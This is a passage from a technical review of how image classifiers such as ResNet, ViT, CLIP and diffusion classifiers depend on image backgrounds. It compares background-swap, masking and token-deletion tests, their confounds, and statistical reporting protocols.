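| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 68.0% | 6.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 67.5% | 9.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 74.5% | 9.5% |

AlexNet's 3.7% accuracy on backgrounds is close to the 3.8% from the earlier study. The five networks trained to recognise ImageNet's classes lost 8 to 14 percentage points when the background was replaced with black, while CLIP lost less than one.

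AlexNet lost 13.8 points in this test but only 7.5 on the crops made by Zhu and colleagues. Differences in training and scoring may explain part of the gap, but it is also plausible because blacking out the background leaves a small object small, while cropping enlarges it, which can make up for some of the lost context. Small objects can therefore be used as evidence both for and against reliance on background. A ping-pong ball that covers 2% of a photograph may be unrecognisable against black but easy to name in a sharp, enlarged crop.

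Enlarging the object does not always help. When Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in on the centre of ObjectNet photographs, the ImageNet-trained networks improved but CLIP got worse. They suggest that CLIP needs some background around an object. But CLIP lost very little accuracy on black backgrounds, so the tight framing may have harmed it more than the missing background did. In the 2026 test by Volkov and colleagues, cropping ImageNet images to the largest box lowered raw accuracy by 6 to 11 points, although stricter scoring explains much of that loss.

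Removing the background is most likely to help when an object is small but sharp, or when several other objects compete with it. It is most likely to hurt when the object is blurred, partly hidden or hard to tell from something similar. It can also hurt when a classifier has learned to associate the object with others that usually appear near it. Borji gives the example of a keyboard that always appears beside a monitor in the training images but alone in a test.

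### Why background-only scores differ

Published background-only scores range from below 1% to above 90%, mostly because the tests differ. The table shows some results for ImageNet photographs. The last column shows whether the network was trained on images with the object hidden in the same way.

| Study and network | Classes | What replaced the object | Accuracy | Trained on such images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
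| Sehwag and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | White | 0.9% | No |
| Taesiri and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | Black | 4.9% | No |
| Bersch and colleagues, average of six | 1,000 | Inpainted scenery | 13.3% | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, AlexNet | 1,000 | Black | 14.4% | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, AlexNet | 127 | Black | 41.7% | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 9 | Black | 34.0% | No |
| Xiao and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 9 | Tiled background | 43.6% | No |

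Accuracy on the background alone depends heavily on the number of classes. Merging 1,000 classes into 127 nearly tripled AlexNet's accuracy on the same photographs, from 14.4% to 41.7%. Chance accuracy rose only from 0.1% to about 0.8%, so guessing explains almost none of the gain. The background often reveals the general kind of object but not the specific class. Consistent with this, Bersch and colleagues found that about 25% of wrong answers fell among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, compared with 3% expected by chance.

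With few classes, chance matters more. One way to allow for it is to calculate

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The 43.6% on nine classes becomes about 0.37, while the 14.4% on 1,000 classes stays at 0.14. The right value for chance can also be unclear. Guessing among nine equal classes gives 11.1%, but a classifier that picks at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes lands in the correct one of the nine groups only 4.1% of the time, because 630 classes belong to none of them.

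The filling affects accuracy mainly when it differs from the one the network was trained on. A ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on black-box backgrounds scored 54.3% on black-box images and 42.5% on tiled ones. Another, trained on tiled backgrounds, scored 50.3% on tiled images and 38.5% on black-box ones. Each network did about 12 points better on the filling it was trained on, so neither filling was harder in itself.

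The two ResNet-18 scores may differ because of the selection of photographs, and the colour of the patch may have made no difference. Sehwag and colleagues left out photographs with very small or very large objects, while Taesiri and colleagues report no such filter. If both networks behaved alike, an accuracy of about 12% on the excluded photographs would explain the whole difference between 0.9% and 4.9%. That is plausible because networks often still gave the right answer after a patch covered a very small object.

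The scores also depend on how answers are marked. When Taesiri and colleagues used revised labels that accept several answers for some photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy on backgrounds rose from 6.2% to 9.8%. Part of the increase may come from other objects still visible outside the box. They also gave each network about 230 zoomed versions of every background and counted a photograph as correct if the network classified any of them correctly. This raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 9.7% to 39.7%, but 230 different random guesses would succeed 23% of the time.

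Classifiers do far better on backgrounds from some collections than from others. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested four networks on whole farm photographs and on patches that showed mostly background. On the WeedCrop collection, average accuracy was 92.2% on whole photographs and 91.1% on the patches. On OpenSprayer, it fell from 93.4% to 70.2%. Some patches came from the centre of the photograph and may have included parts of the plants.

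Backgrounds can also contain clues other than scenery. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) reports tests on 20-by-20-pixel patches from the top left corner of each image. Accuracy was 17% on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, compared with 10% for guessing. On Coil-20, a collection made under controlled conditions, it was about 28%, compared with 5% for guessing. The patches looked alike to the naked eye, so the networks probably used slight differences in lighting or image processing between classes. Such differences would also raise the score in a background-only test, even if the scene had no connection with the object.

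## Does a drop in accuracy prove that the classifier relied on the background?

No, because a drop shows that changing the background made the classifier fail on some photographs, but not why. The classifier may have lost useful information about the class, or the altered background may itself have caused errors.

### From a drop to a conclusion

The argument for reliance has four steps:

1. The classifier gets fewer altered photographs right than untouched ones.
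2. The altered and untouched versions differ only outside the object's box.
3. This difference matters only because the altered versions lack class information that the original backgrounds held.
4. The classifier therefore used that information.

A tester can establish steps 1 and 2 with enough photographs and a correct program. Step 3 is the weak point, because removing the background from an image always means replacing it with something else.

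Suppose a classifier recognises a terrier on a lawn, but not when the contents of its bounding box are pasted onto a street scene. The classifier may have relied on the lawn, but it may also have failed because its training included no pasted images, because the edge of the box looked like part of an object, because the street contained a car, or because the busy paving changed the features it computed for the dog. Any of these could lower accuracy, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the background.

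### Networks with known training

One way to check the test is to run it on networks whose use of backgrounds is known in advance. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and tested it on all the others. The table shows five of these networks, with the background gap in the last column.

| Training images | Original | Object on black | Same-class background | Random-class background | Next-class background | Background gap |
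|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 63.2% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 20.2 |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 61.7% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% | 23.0 |
| Random-class backgrounds | 73.2% | 74.9% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 71.1% | −0.2 |
| Next-class backgrounds | 52.3% | 59.6% | 48.5% | 53.3% | 78.1% | −4.8 |
| Objects on black | 54.6% | 84.2% | 47.6% | 35.9% | 33.0% | 11.8 |

The network trained on random-class backgrounds could not learn to predict the label from the background, because the two were unrelated. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contain the object, so the test shows low reliance where reliance should be low. This training also lowered accuracy by 12.7 points on original photographs, where the background does help.

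The test also shows a large drop in accuracy for a network that should rely heavily on the background. This network was trained on next-class images, in which every dog had a bird background, so a bird background predicted "dog". Its accuracy fell by 25 points when random backgrounds removed this pattern. On tiled backgrounds with no object, it scored 8.2%, below the 11% expected from guessing, because the rule it had learned gave the wrong class.

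Exposure to pasted objects alone does not explain why the accuracy of the network trained on random backgrounds hardly varied. Training on same-class backgrounds included just as many pasted objects, and that network's gap was 23.0 points. The gap disappeared only when training broke the link between object and scene.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that a drop in accuracy doesn't always mean the classifier relied on the background. This network was trained on images of objects on plain black backgrounds, so it had almost no scenery to learn from. Its accuracy still fell 48 points when the same objects appeared on random backgrounds, and most of that loss can't come from removing a helpful background.

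Even this network had a background gap of 11.8 points, which casts doubt on the gap as a measure of reliance on backgrounds. One possible reason is that the researchers checked object outlines by hand only in the test set, so bits of background may have remained around the training objects. Another is that the donor backgrounds contain traces of the objects removed from them. Whatever the reason, a gap of several points does not prove that a network learned to use backgrounds.

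### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Changing how the classifier is trained and repeating the test can also show what caused a drop. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* pastes training objects onto random scenes without needing outlines for the whole training set. People mark which patches show the object in a few hundred photographs, and a detector learns to mark the rest. An inpainting network fills the holes left by the removed objects, and a program resizes, moves or rotates each object before pasting it.

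The clearest results come from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, only 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The researchers removed these, so that background and class matched perfectly, and labelled patches in 287 images. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 33.4% with standard training and 92.2% with swapping. Overall accuracy rose from 68.4% to 95.1%.

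The standard network's low accuracy must come mainly from the link between bird and background. Unfamiliar seams can't explain it, because all of the network's training images were also made by pasting.

Results on other datasets varied. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs in six settings, and its versions differ in how the settings predict the breed. Swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5% in one version and from 51.3% to 64.3% in another, but made no difference in an easy version where standard training already reached 89.1%. On a new set of generated vehicles, swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. Some of these gains may come from resizing and rotating the objects rather than from the swap. The experiments did not include ImageNet-9, so the effect on ImageNet's classes is unknown.

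### Are composites simply unfamiliar?

A classifier might fail on composites because it was trained on ordinary photographs, which contain no pasted objects. If so, training on composites should help. In the ImageNet-9 table, the network trained on original photographs lost 12.2 points of accuracy when a same-class background replaced the real one. The network trained on same-class composites scored only 0.6 points higher on those images.

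Unfamiliarity therefore seems to account for a small part of that loss. Damage to the object, or missing details from its original scene, is a more likely cause. The comparison is not conclusive, because composites may be worse training images, which could have cancelled some of the benefit of training on them.

The standard control takes the replacement background from another image of the object's own class, which involves the same pasting as the test. For cut-outs, researchers can also paste the object back into its own photograph, as Li did with COCO. This second control doesn't work for whole boxes, because pasting a box back into its own photograph reproduces the original, with no seam.

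### Missing-pixel bias

Blank or noisy backgrounds have a related problem, which researchers call missingness bias. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 cannot ignore a blacked-out region as a person can, because it needs a value for every pixel and processes black pixels like any others.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided 10,000 ImageNet validation images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and measured the effect of removing more and more of them. For ResNet-50, they removed patches by painting them black. In one example, the network recognised a flatworm in the full photograph but predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" depending on which patches were missing.

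The same thing happened on a large scale. Blacking out half of each image at random shifted ResNet-50's predictions towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was missing, its new predictions mostly had little to do with the original ones.

These wrong answers are better evidence of bias than the number of errors. ResNet-50 also changed its answers quickly when the researchers first removed the patches that looked least important, which tend to show background. Those changes alone don't show that the network needed the background, because the black squares left in place of the patches could also have caused them. An answer like "crossword puzzle" suggests that the network was responding to the grid of black squares rather than to the loss of a lawn.

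Jain and colleagues found much the same bias with other fillings: the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, and a random colour for every pixel, which resembles a noise background. Blurring the patches reduced the bias but left the scene partly recognisable. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a fixed fill value does not necessarily remove information, and that the pattern of a random removal can add information that misleads the network.

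The choice of fill can even determine which part of an image seems to matter. LIME covers random parts of an image and estimates from the results which parts support the classifier's answer. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the regions LIME picked with different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

A test that keeps the object's bounding box replaces one large connected region rather than scattered squares, so it should make the classifier predict "crossword puzzle" less often. Consistent with this, the bias was weaker but still present when the researchers removed very large patches.

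They also ran a test closer to the box test, on 21,634 COCO photographs of people. They removed the regions inside the people's bounding boxes, except where these overlapped another object, and checked whether the network still reported the same objects in the rest of the image. Blacking out the people changed ResNet-50's answers about the other objects more than removing them changed a transformer's. Some of the ResNet's apparent reliance on people may therefore be a reaction to black rectangles. The two networks may also differ in how much they use context, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the effect comes from the rectangles.

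### Removing the background from a transformer

Vision transformers allow a cleaner removal. A transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Later layers can work on any number of tokens, so a program can remove a region by deleting its tokens after this first step and leaving the others unchanged. The network then processes no black pixels and no edge between object and filling.

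Jain and colleagues tested this on ViT-S, a transformer about the same size as ResNet-50. It kept its original prediction on far more images than ResNet-50 did, and when its prediction changed, the new one was usually related to the original. For the flatworm, its only mistake was "sea slug". Painting the patches black instead of deleting their tokens gave worse results, but they were still much better than ResNet-50's. So the advantage comes partly from the kind of network and partly from deleting the tokens.

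A reduced set of tokens is also unfamiliar to a network trained on complete images. To test whether this matters, the researchers trained new networks on images with half the patches missing. ResNet-50 became much more stable, while ViT-S hardly changed. Hooker and colleagues proposed this kind of retraining in 2018. Its main drawback is that the retrained network is no longer the network under study. For a transformer, deleting tokens makes retraining unnecessary.

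The bounding box rarely lines up with the patches. In the worked example, the box runs from 44 to 181 pixels across and from 52 to 189 down. Keeping every patch it touches keeps 10 columns and 9 rows, or 90 of the 196 patches. That is 46% of the image, although the box covers only 37%. Keeping only the patches that lie completely inside the box leaves 56, or 29%, and trims the object. The larger set avoids trimming the object but slightly understates reliance on the background, because more of the background remains.

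If accuracy still falls when the background tokens are removed, missing information is a much better explanation than it would be with black or noisy pixels. The positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the size and location of the box, but so would any test that keeps the object.

For convolutional networks, the nearest equivalent is the method of Balasubramanian and Feizi, which keeps covered pixels out of the calculation.

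### Edges, outlines and the size of the hole

The boundary between the object and the new background can itself be a strong feature. A box adds four straight lines to the image, and ImageNet has several rectangular classes, such as envelope, television and book jacket.

For cut-out objects, the evidence suggests that seams matter little when comparing composites with each other. In ImageNet-OOC1k, controlling for jumps in brightness and colour along the outline hardly changed the results. A box test needs its own check, such as slightly darkening everything outside the box in the original image. This creates an edge without removing any information, so any fall in accuracy would come from the edge or the darkening. If the classifier names rectangular objects such as "envelope" more often with every kind of donor image, that would also suggest that the edge is affecting its answers.

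The problem with background-only tests is that the shape of the hole can reveal the object's class. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on random backgrounds, where scenery didn't help predict the class, so its score on images without objects mostly reflects information from the holes. It scored 15.3% when a black rectangle covered the object and 26.7% when a black silhouette did, compared with 11.1% for guessing. The outline alone therefore seems to add about 11 points.

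The bounding rectangle reveals the object's size. The network trained on objects against black scored about 23% on backgrounds alone, compared with about 15% for the one trained on random backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first network learned to use size more because size is easier to measure against black.

The same leak can affect composites, because a donor's filled hole may still be visible around the pasted object. The size of the hole can then indicate the donor's class, which is the right answer for a same-class donor but a wrong one for a random-class donor. This would widen the background gap even if the classifier ignored the scenery. To prevent this, a tester can choose same-class and random-class donors with holes of similar size, or use only donors whose holes the kept box will cover.

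### A second object in the donor

A classifier that names an object left in the donor has not necessarily lost anything it needed.

A second object can also cause a wrong prediction even when the model doesn't predict that object. In 2018 work that Xiao and colleagues summarise, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos copied objects from one COCO photograph into another, and detectors sometimes made new mistakes about objects already in the picture.

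Counting how often the wrong answer matches the donor image's class is a useful start, but it doesn't show whether a bird in the donor image or the bird's usual scenery caused the error. A better control places the same kept box on each donor image twice, once with the donor's object present and once with it removed. The difference in accuracy estimates the effect of the second object. If same-class and random-class donors still give different accuracy with their objects removed, that difference is more likely to come from the scene.

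### When the background changes the object's features

A box test changes the network's features for the object even though it keeps the object's pixels. Each layer combines neighbouring regions, so the background gradually affects the features at the object's location. A cluttered background could degrade these features even in a network that never learned to use scenes. This effect probably accounts for much of the 48-point loss of the network trained on objects against black.

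Wang and Lu traced how the background's influence moves through a network. For ImageNet-9, they paired two composites of the same object in the same position, one with a background from the object's own class and one with a background from a random class. They kept the pairs in which changing the background lowered the predicted class's score by at least 0.5.

They ran both images through the network. At a chosen depth, they took the features at the background's location in the random-class image and copied them into the same-class image, then let the network finish. They repeated this at 17 depths in ResNet-50 and 13 in ViT-B/16. The result is a ratio:

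W = (s_same − s_copied) / (s_same − s_random),

where each s is the final score of the class that the network predicted for the same-class image. Suppose that score is 9 with the same-class background and 6 with the random one. If copying the features at an early layer gives 6.3, then W is 2.7/3, or 0.9, and the effect of the background still sits almost entirely at the background's location. If copying them at a later layer gives 8.7, W is only 0.1, so most of the effect has moved elsewhere.

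Wang and Lu define "lock-in" as W staying at or below 0.2 for three successive depths. This happened in 83.8% of the pairs for ResNet-50 and 87.1% for ViT-B/16, typically about two thirds of the way through the network. Before that point, the difference between the two images had usually begun to spread beyond the background region.

Several controls support the finding. Neither exchanging a background for another of the same type nor copying features from random regions produced the same pattern. Copying a wider region delayed lock-in but did not prevent it.

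The researchers selected pairs with a clear effect, so these percentages don't measure the share of ImageNet photographs whose classification depends on the background. Some lock-in also follows from the design of the transformer. Its final layer normally uses only the class token, which the researchers never replaced, so copying patches at the very end can't change the answer.

The experiment confirms that a background affects more than the processing of its own location, but it doesn't distinguish between the loss of background information and interference from the replacement or noise, since either would lower accuracy.

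Wang and Lu also trained a module that rebuilds the features at the background's location before lock-in. It cut ResNet-50's background gap from 14.1 to 7.7 points and ViT-B/16's from 13.1 to 7.0, while accuracy on original images fell by 0.2 points. Accuracy on objects without natural scenery rose by almost 5 points. The networks may have relied less on the scene, or they may have become better at classifying objects in unusual surroundings.

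Accuracy can drop because the classifier lost information from the background or because the replacement interfered with it, and testing several replacements helps to tell these apart. Plain grey, noise and deleted tokens all remove the scene, so large differences in accuracy between them must come from the replacement. A drop that stays about the same across all of them is better evidence that the classifier relied on the background.

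### A protocol for reporting a drop

The headline drop compares untouched photographs with random-class donors. A report should give the following comparisons beside it, using the same objects throughout.

| Comparison | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|
| Same-class donors and random-class donors | The effect of the background's class (the background gap) |
| Untouched photographs and copies darkened outside the box | The effect of a visible edge |
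| Donors with their objects and the same donors emptied | The effect of a second object |
| Plain grey and Gaussian noise | The effect of the filling |
| Grey patches and deleted tokens, for transformers | The effect of processing a filling at all |

A classifier trained on random backgrounds is a useful reference. If it has a large background gap on the new test set, the images that supplied the backgrounds probably differ in something other than their scenes.

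To keep the comparisons paired, every version of a photograph should have the same crop and the same bounding box in the same place. Same-class donors must exclude the photograph itself, and random-class donors should exclude the object's own class. It helps to match the two groups of donors for brightness, texture and the size of any filled hole. Five or ten donors of each kind per object are better than one, and every classifier should be tested with the same list of donors.

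Pairing also narrows the uncertainty range. With one image per condition, let n be the number of photographs, b the number that go from right to wrong, and c the number that go from wrong to right. Then

drop = (b − c) / n,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

and an approximate 95% range is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

In the earlier example, 150 of 1,000 photographs went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, a drop of 12 points. The standard error is √(180 − 14.4)/1,000, or 1.29 points, so the range runs from about 9.5 to 14.5 points. If the two accuracies were 80% and 68%, treating them as independent would give a range of plus or minus 3.8 points instead of 2.5.

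When each object is tested on backgrounds from several donors, the tester first calculates a difference for each photograph, such as the share of same-class donors with which the classifier still labels the object correctly minus the same share for random-class donors. The drop is the average of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of photographs.

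A bootstrap gives a range without this formula. Wang and Lu draw photographs at random with replacement until they have a new sample of the original size, recalculate the result, and repeat this 10,000 times. The range is the middle 95% of the results. They keep all versions of a photograph together in each draw, and use the same draws for both methods when comparing two. If many objects share a few donors, the tester should resample the donors as well, because one unusually difficult background could otherwise affect hundreds of images without widening the range.

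## Do more accurate and newer models rely less on the background?

More accurate models usually lose fewer percentage points when the background changes. They also tend to recognise more objects from the background alone, so a smaller drop doesn't mean they ignore the background.

### The 32-network study

Sehwag and colleagues found both patterns in 2020. They tested 32 published networks on the 31,801 ImageNet photographs that met their limits on object size. The networks ranged from small ones such as MobileNetV3 to large ones trained on about a billion images. In one test the researchers kept the object and made the background white or textured. In the other they kept the background and covered the object with a white patch.

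Accuracy fell on white and textured backgrounds, but the networks that were most accurate on unaltered photographs generally lost the least. The researchers describe the drops on Gaussian noise and flat colours only for ResNet-18, so they don't compare networks on those backgrounds.

When the patch covered the object, the stronger networks again did better. The table shows seven of the 32.

| Network | Unaltered photographs | Background alone |
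|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.5% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 81.7% | 2.28% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
| ResNeXt-50, semi-weakly supervised | 84.6% | 3.75% |
| ResNeXt-101 32x48d | 87.4% | 5.88% |

The largest ResNeXt correctly classified about 1,870 of the hidden objects, compared with about 280 for ResNet-18. Its overall accuracy was less than a fifth higher than ResNet-18's, but its accuracy on backgrounds was more than six times as high.

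Sehwag and colleagues used ResNet-18 as a baseline to account for objects that faulty bounding boxes leave in the background. The difference from this baseline is a safer figure than the ratio. If leftover objects added 0.5 points to every network's score, the true scores of the largest ResNeXt and ResNet-18 would be 5.38% and 0.39%. The difference between them would still be 5 points, but the ratio would be 14 instead of 6.6.

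The difference may still be inflated if stronger networks recognise more of the leftovers. But leftovers could explain all of it only if about 5% of the photographs had some that the ResNeXt recognised and ResNet-18 missed. When the ImageNet organisers checked ten categories, only 2.1% of photographs had an object without a box. Unless the boxes are much worse in the other categories, leftovers probably explain less than half of the difference.

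### Why a stronger network can do better on both tests

A network can learn more about both objects and scenes at the same time. Suppose a weak network gets 3 points of evidence for the correct class from the object and 1 from the background, while a strong network gets 8 from the object and 3 from the background. A rival class scores 2 when the object is hidden and 4 when a new background replaces the old one.

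With the object hidden, the weak network scores 1 against 2 and fails, while the strong one scores 3 against 2 and succeeds. On the new background, the weak network scores 3 against 4 and fails again, while the strong one scores 8 against 4 and succeeds. The original background adds three times as much to the strong network's score, but only the strong network is still correct without it. The strong network therefore relies more on the background if reliance means the fall in the correct class's score, but less if it means the fall in accuracy.

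We can't tell from the study which property of the stronger networks was responsible, because size, design and training data changed together. Data is probably not the whole explanation, since EfficientNet-B1 and the semi-weakly supervised ResNeXt-50 had almost the same accuracy on backgrounds, even though only the ResNeXt was trained on about a billion images.

Later background-only tests only partly fit the trend. Among the six networks in the 2023 test described earlier, accuracy on backgrounds rose from 3.7% for AlexNet to almost 10% for the two transformers. In a 2026 test of 35 models by Bersch and colleagues, BEiT and ConvNeXt models scored highest, with the correct class among their top five guesses for up to about 40% of emptied scenes. CLIP models scored lower, so strong models differ considerably in how well they can identify the correct class from the scene alone.

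### ObjectCompose: backgrounds drawn to order

White and textured backgrounds look artificial. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) generates new backgrounds around real objects. A segmentation model outlines the object, and Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, fills in the rest from a prompt. The prompt can be the object's class name, an automatic caption of the original photograph, or a request for a coloured or textured background.

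The resulting test set, ImageNet-B, has 5,505 photographs from 582 classes. The table shows results on 1,000 of them for a smaller and a larger network from each of three families.

| Network | Original | Caption | Colour | Texture | Drop, caption | Drop, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 95.5% | 85.5% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 10.0 | 30.8 |
| ViT-S | 97.5% | 89.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 8.4 | 17.1 |
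| Swin-T | 97.9% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 84.1% | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| Swin-S | 98.3% | 92.1% | 86.1% | 85.8% | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.5% | 93.9% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 4.6 | 13.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 99.1% | 94.5% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 4.6 | 9.0 |

The larger network in each family lost less accuracy on textured backgrounds. On backgrounds generated from the caption, which look more like ordinary scenes, size made no real difference within the Swin and ResNet families. Larger networks may therefore do better partly because unusual patterns affect them less.

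All the drops in accuracy are probably overestimates. Malik and colleagues selected photographs that these same networks, along with a seventh, mostly classified correctly, so accuracy had little room to rise when the images were changed. For colours and textures, they also report the result from the worst of several prompts.

CLIP models lost an average of 18.6 points on textures, and here the larger model did not always do better. ViT-L/14 lost 20.8 points, while the smaller ViT-B/16 lost 17.0. EVA-CLIP models, which were trained with an improved method, lost an average of 11.6 points. EVA-CLIP's ViT-L/14 lost 10.3, about half as much as CLIP's, so models of about the same size can differ greatly.

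### Diffusion classifiers

Image generators can also classify images. Stable Diffusion learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, guided by a text description. To use it as a classifier, a program adds noise to a photograph and runs the network with each possible label as the description. It then picks the label with the smallest prediction error, averaged over many noise levels.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, July 2026) compared a diffusion classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2 with a large CLIP model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. The study used 525 photographs from 20 of the ImageNet-B classes. It added a sixth condition, the object cut out and shown with no background, to the original photographs and the four kinds of generated background.

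| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Drawn from class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Drawn from caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Altered colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| None | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 14.7 points on altered colours and 19.1 on textures, compared with 5.5 and 7.4 for OpenCLIP. (The paper's summary puts OpenCLIP's drop at about 2 points, which does not match its own results.)

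The images without a background help explain the drops. The diffusion classifier lost 10.1 points when the background was removed and another 8.9 when a texture replaced it. OpenCLIP lost 0.4 and 7.0 points, so almost all of its drop came from the added texture.

Fathi and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring rule, which adds up the error over every pixel. A large background can outweigh a small object, as in the earlier calculation for a ResNet. If the object covers a fifth of the image, the correct label beats a wrong label that suits the scene only if it lowers the error per object pixel more than four times as much as the wrong label lowers it per background pixel. A ResNet can learn during training to give unhelpful regions little weight, but a generator has to predict the noise everywhere, so its training doesn't reward ignoring the background.

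As evidence, the researchers measured the ratio of the error on the object to the error on the background. It was about 0.4 to 0.5 with ordinary backgrounds and 0.25 to 0.35 with altered colours and textures. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a complicated texture may be hard to predict under every label, and an error that is the same for all labels cannot change which label is chosen.

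The two classifiers share a text encoder, the part that turns labels into numbers, so the labels can't explain the difference, but their training data and image networks differ. A version of Stable Diffusion 2 also drew the backgrounds, which may have helped the diffusion classifier on backgrounds drawn from the class name. The newer Stable Diffusion 3 did no better. Its accuracy on textures fell from 42.1% to 26.7%, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers, while its predecessor lost about a fifth.

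### CounterAnimal

CLIP models had done well on many altered versions of ImageNet, which suggested that training on captions might reduce their reliance on misleading cues. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that those test sets targeted the cues that mislead ImageNet classifiers rather than those that mislead CLIP. They built CounterAnimal, the collection of animals in common and uncommon settings described earlier.

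They collected photographs of each animal from the nature website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million images from the LAION collection, on these photographs. For each animal, they kept the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate ("easy") and those with the background on which it was least accurate ("hard"), if the two accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points. This left 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

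The model used to choose the photographs scored 30.2 points lower on the hard set than on the easy set. Other ViT-B/32 models, trained on different data, scored 22 to 24 points lower. So part of the gap was specific to the model used for selection, but most of it also appeared in the other models.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models between the easy and hard photographs. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 and a CLIP ViT-B/16 share the same design and had almost the same accuracy on the easy photographs (85.0%), but the ImageNet model lost 10.0 points on the hard ones and the CLIP model lost 14.4. The comparison is unfair to CLIP because a CLIP model chose the backgrounds. If an ImageNet classifier had chosen them, the ImageNet model might have lost more.

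### How much of CounterAnimal's gap comes from the background?

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* tests this by cutting out the animals. A CLIP ViT-L/14 had a gap of 15.0 points on whole photographs and 8.5 points on enlarged cut-outs against grey. The background therefore explains at most about 6.5 points of this model's gap, and enlarging the animals may account for some of that.

For AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes a mask as an extra input, the gap shrank much less, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. The paper presents this as further evidence that the background matters little. It is much weaker evidence, because the mask only marks the region to focus on and leaves the background visible.

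In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) grouped similar image patches, blocked one group at a time, and measured how much this weakened the match between the image and the predicted label. They called an error background-driven if the groups that mattered most lay mainly in the background.

By this measure, a CLIP ViT-B/16 got 32.1% of the easy photographs wrong, and 6.23% of those errors were background-driven. For the hard photographs, the figures were 46.6% and 7.26%. Background-driven errors rose from 2.0% of the easy photographs to 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. In most of the other errors, the model confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

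This is probably an underestimate. A savannah background may change the prediction from jaguar to cheetah even though the animal's coat supplies most of the evidence for both. The method would count that mistake as driven by the object. The cut-out test would detect the background's influence, which may be why it attributes more of the gap to the background.

### CLIP on edited backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and had an image-editing model place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. In a user study reported in the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), people gave the edited images an average of 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the object.

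A CLIP ViT-B/16 lost an average of 23.8 points, but the losses ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others, so a model's average loss can be a poor guide to its loss on a particular class. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) suggests that models largely share such differences between classes. Across the 89 models it compared, the effects of misleading cues on each class had an average pairwise correlation of 0.69.

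The editing itself may have caused some of the drop, but how much is unknown because COVAR has no version in which the editor redraws a similar background. The share of background-driven errors is more informative than the total drop, though it has the weakness described above.

### Size, with the training data held fixed

Wang and colleagues tested six CLIP models in five sizes, all trained on the same two billion images. In each model's name, the letters give its size and the number is the width of each image patch in pixels. The last column is the error rate on hard photographs divided by the error rate on easy ones.

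| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

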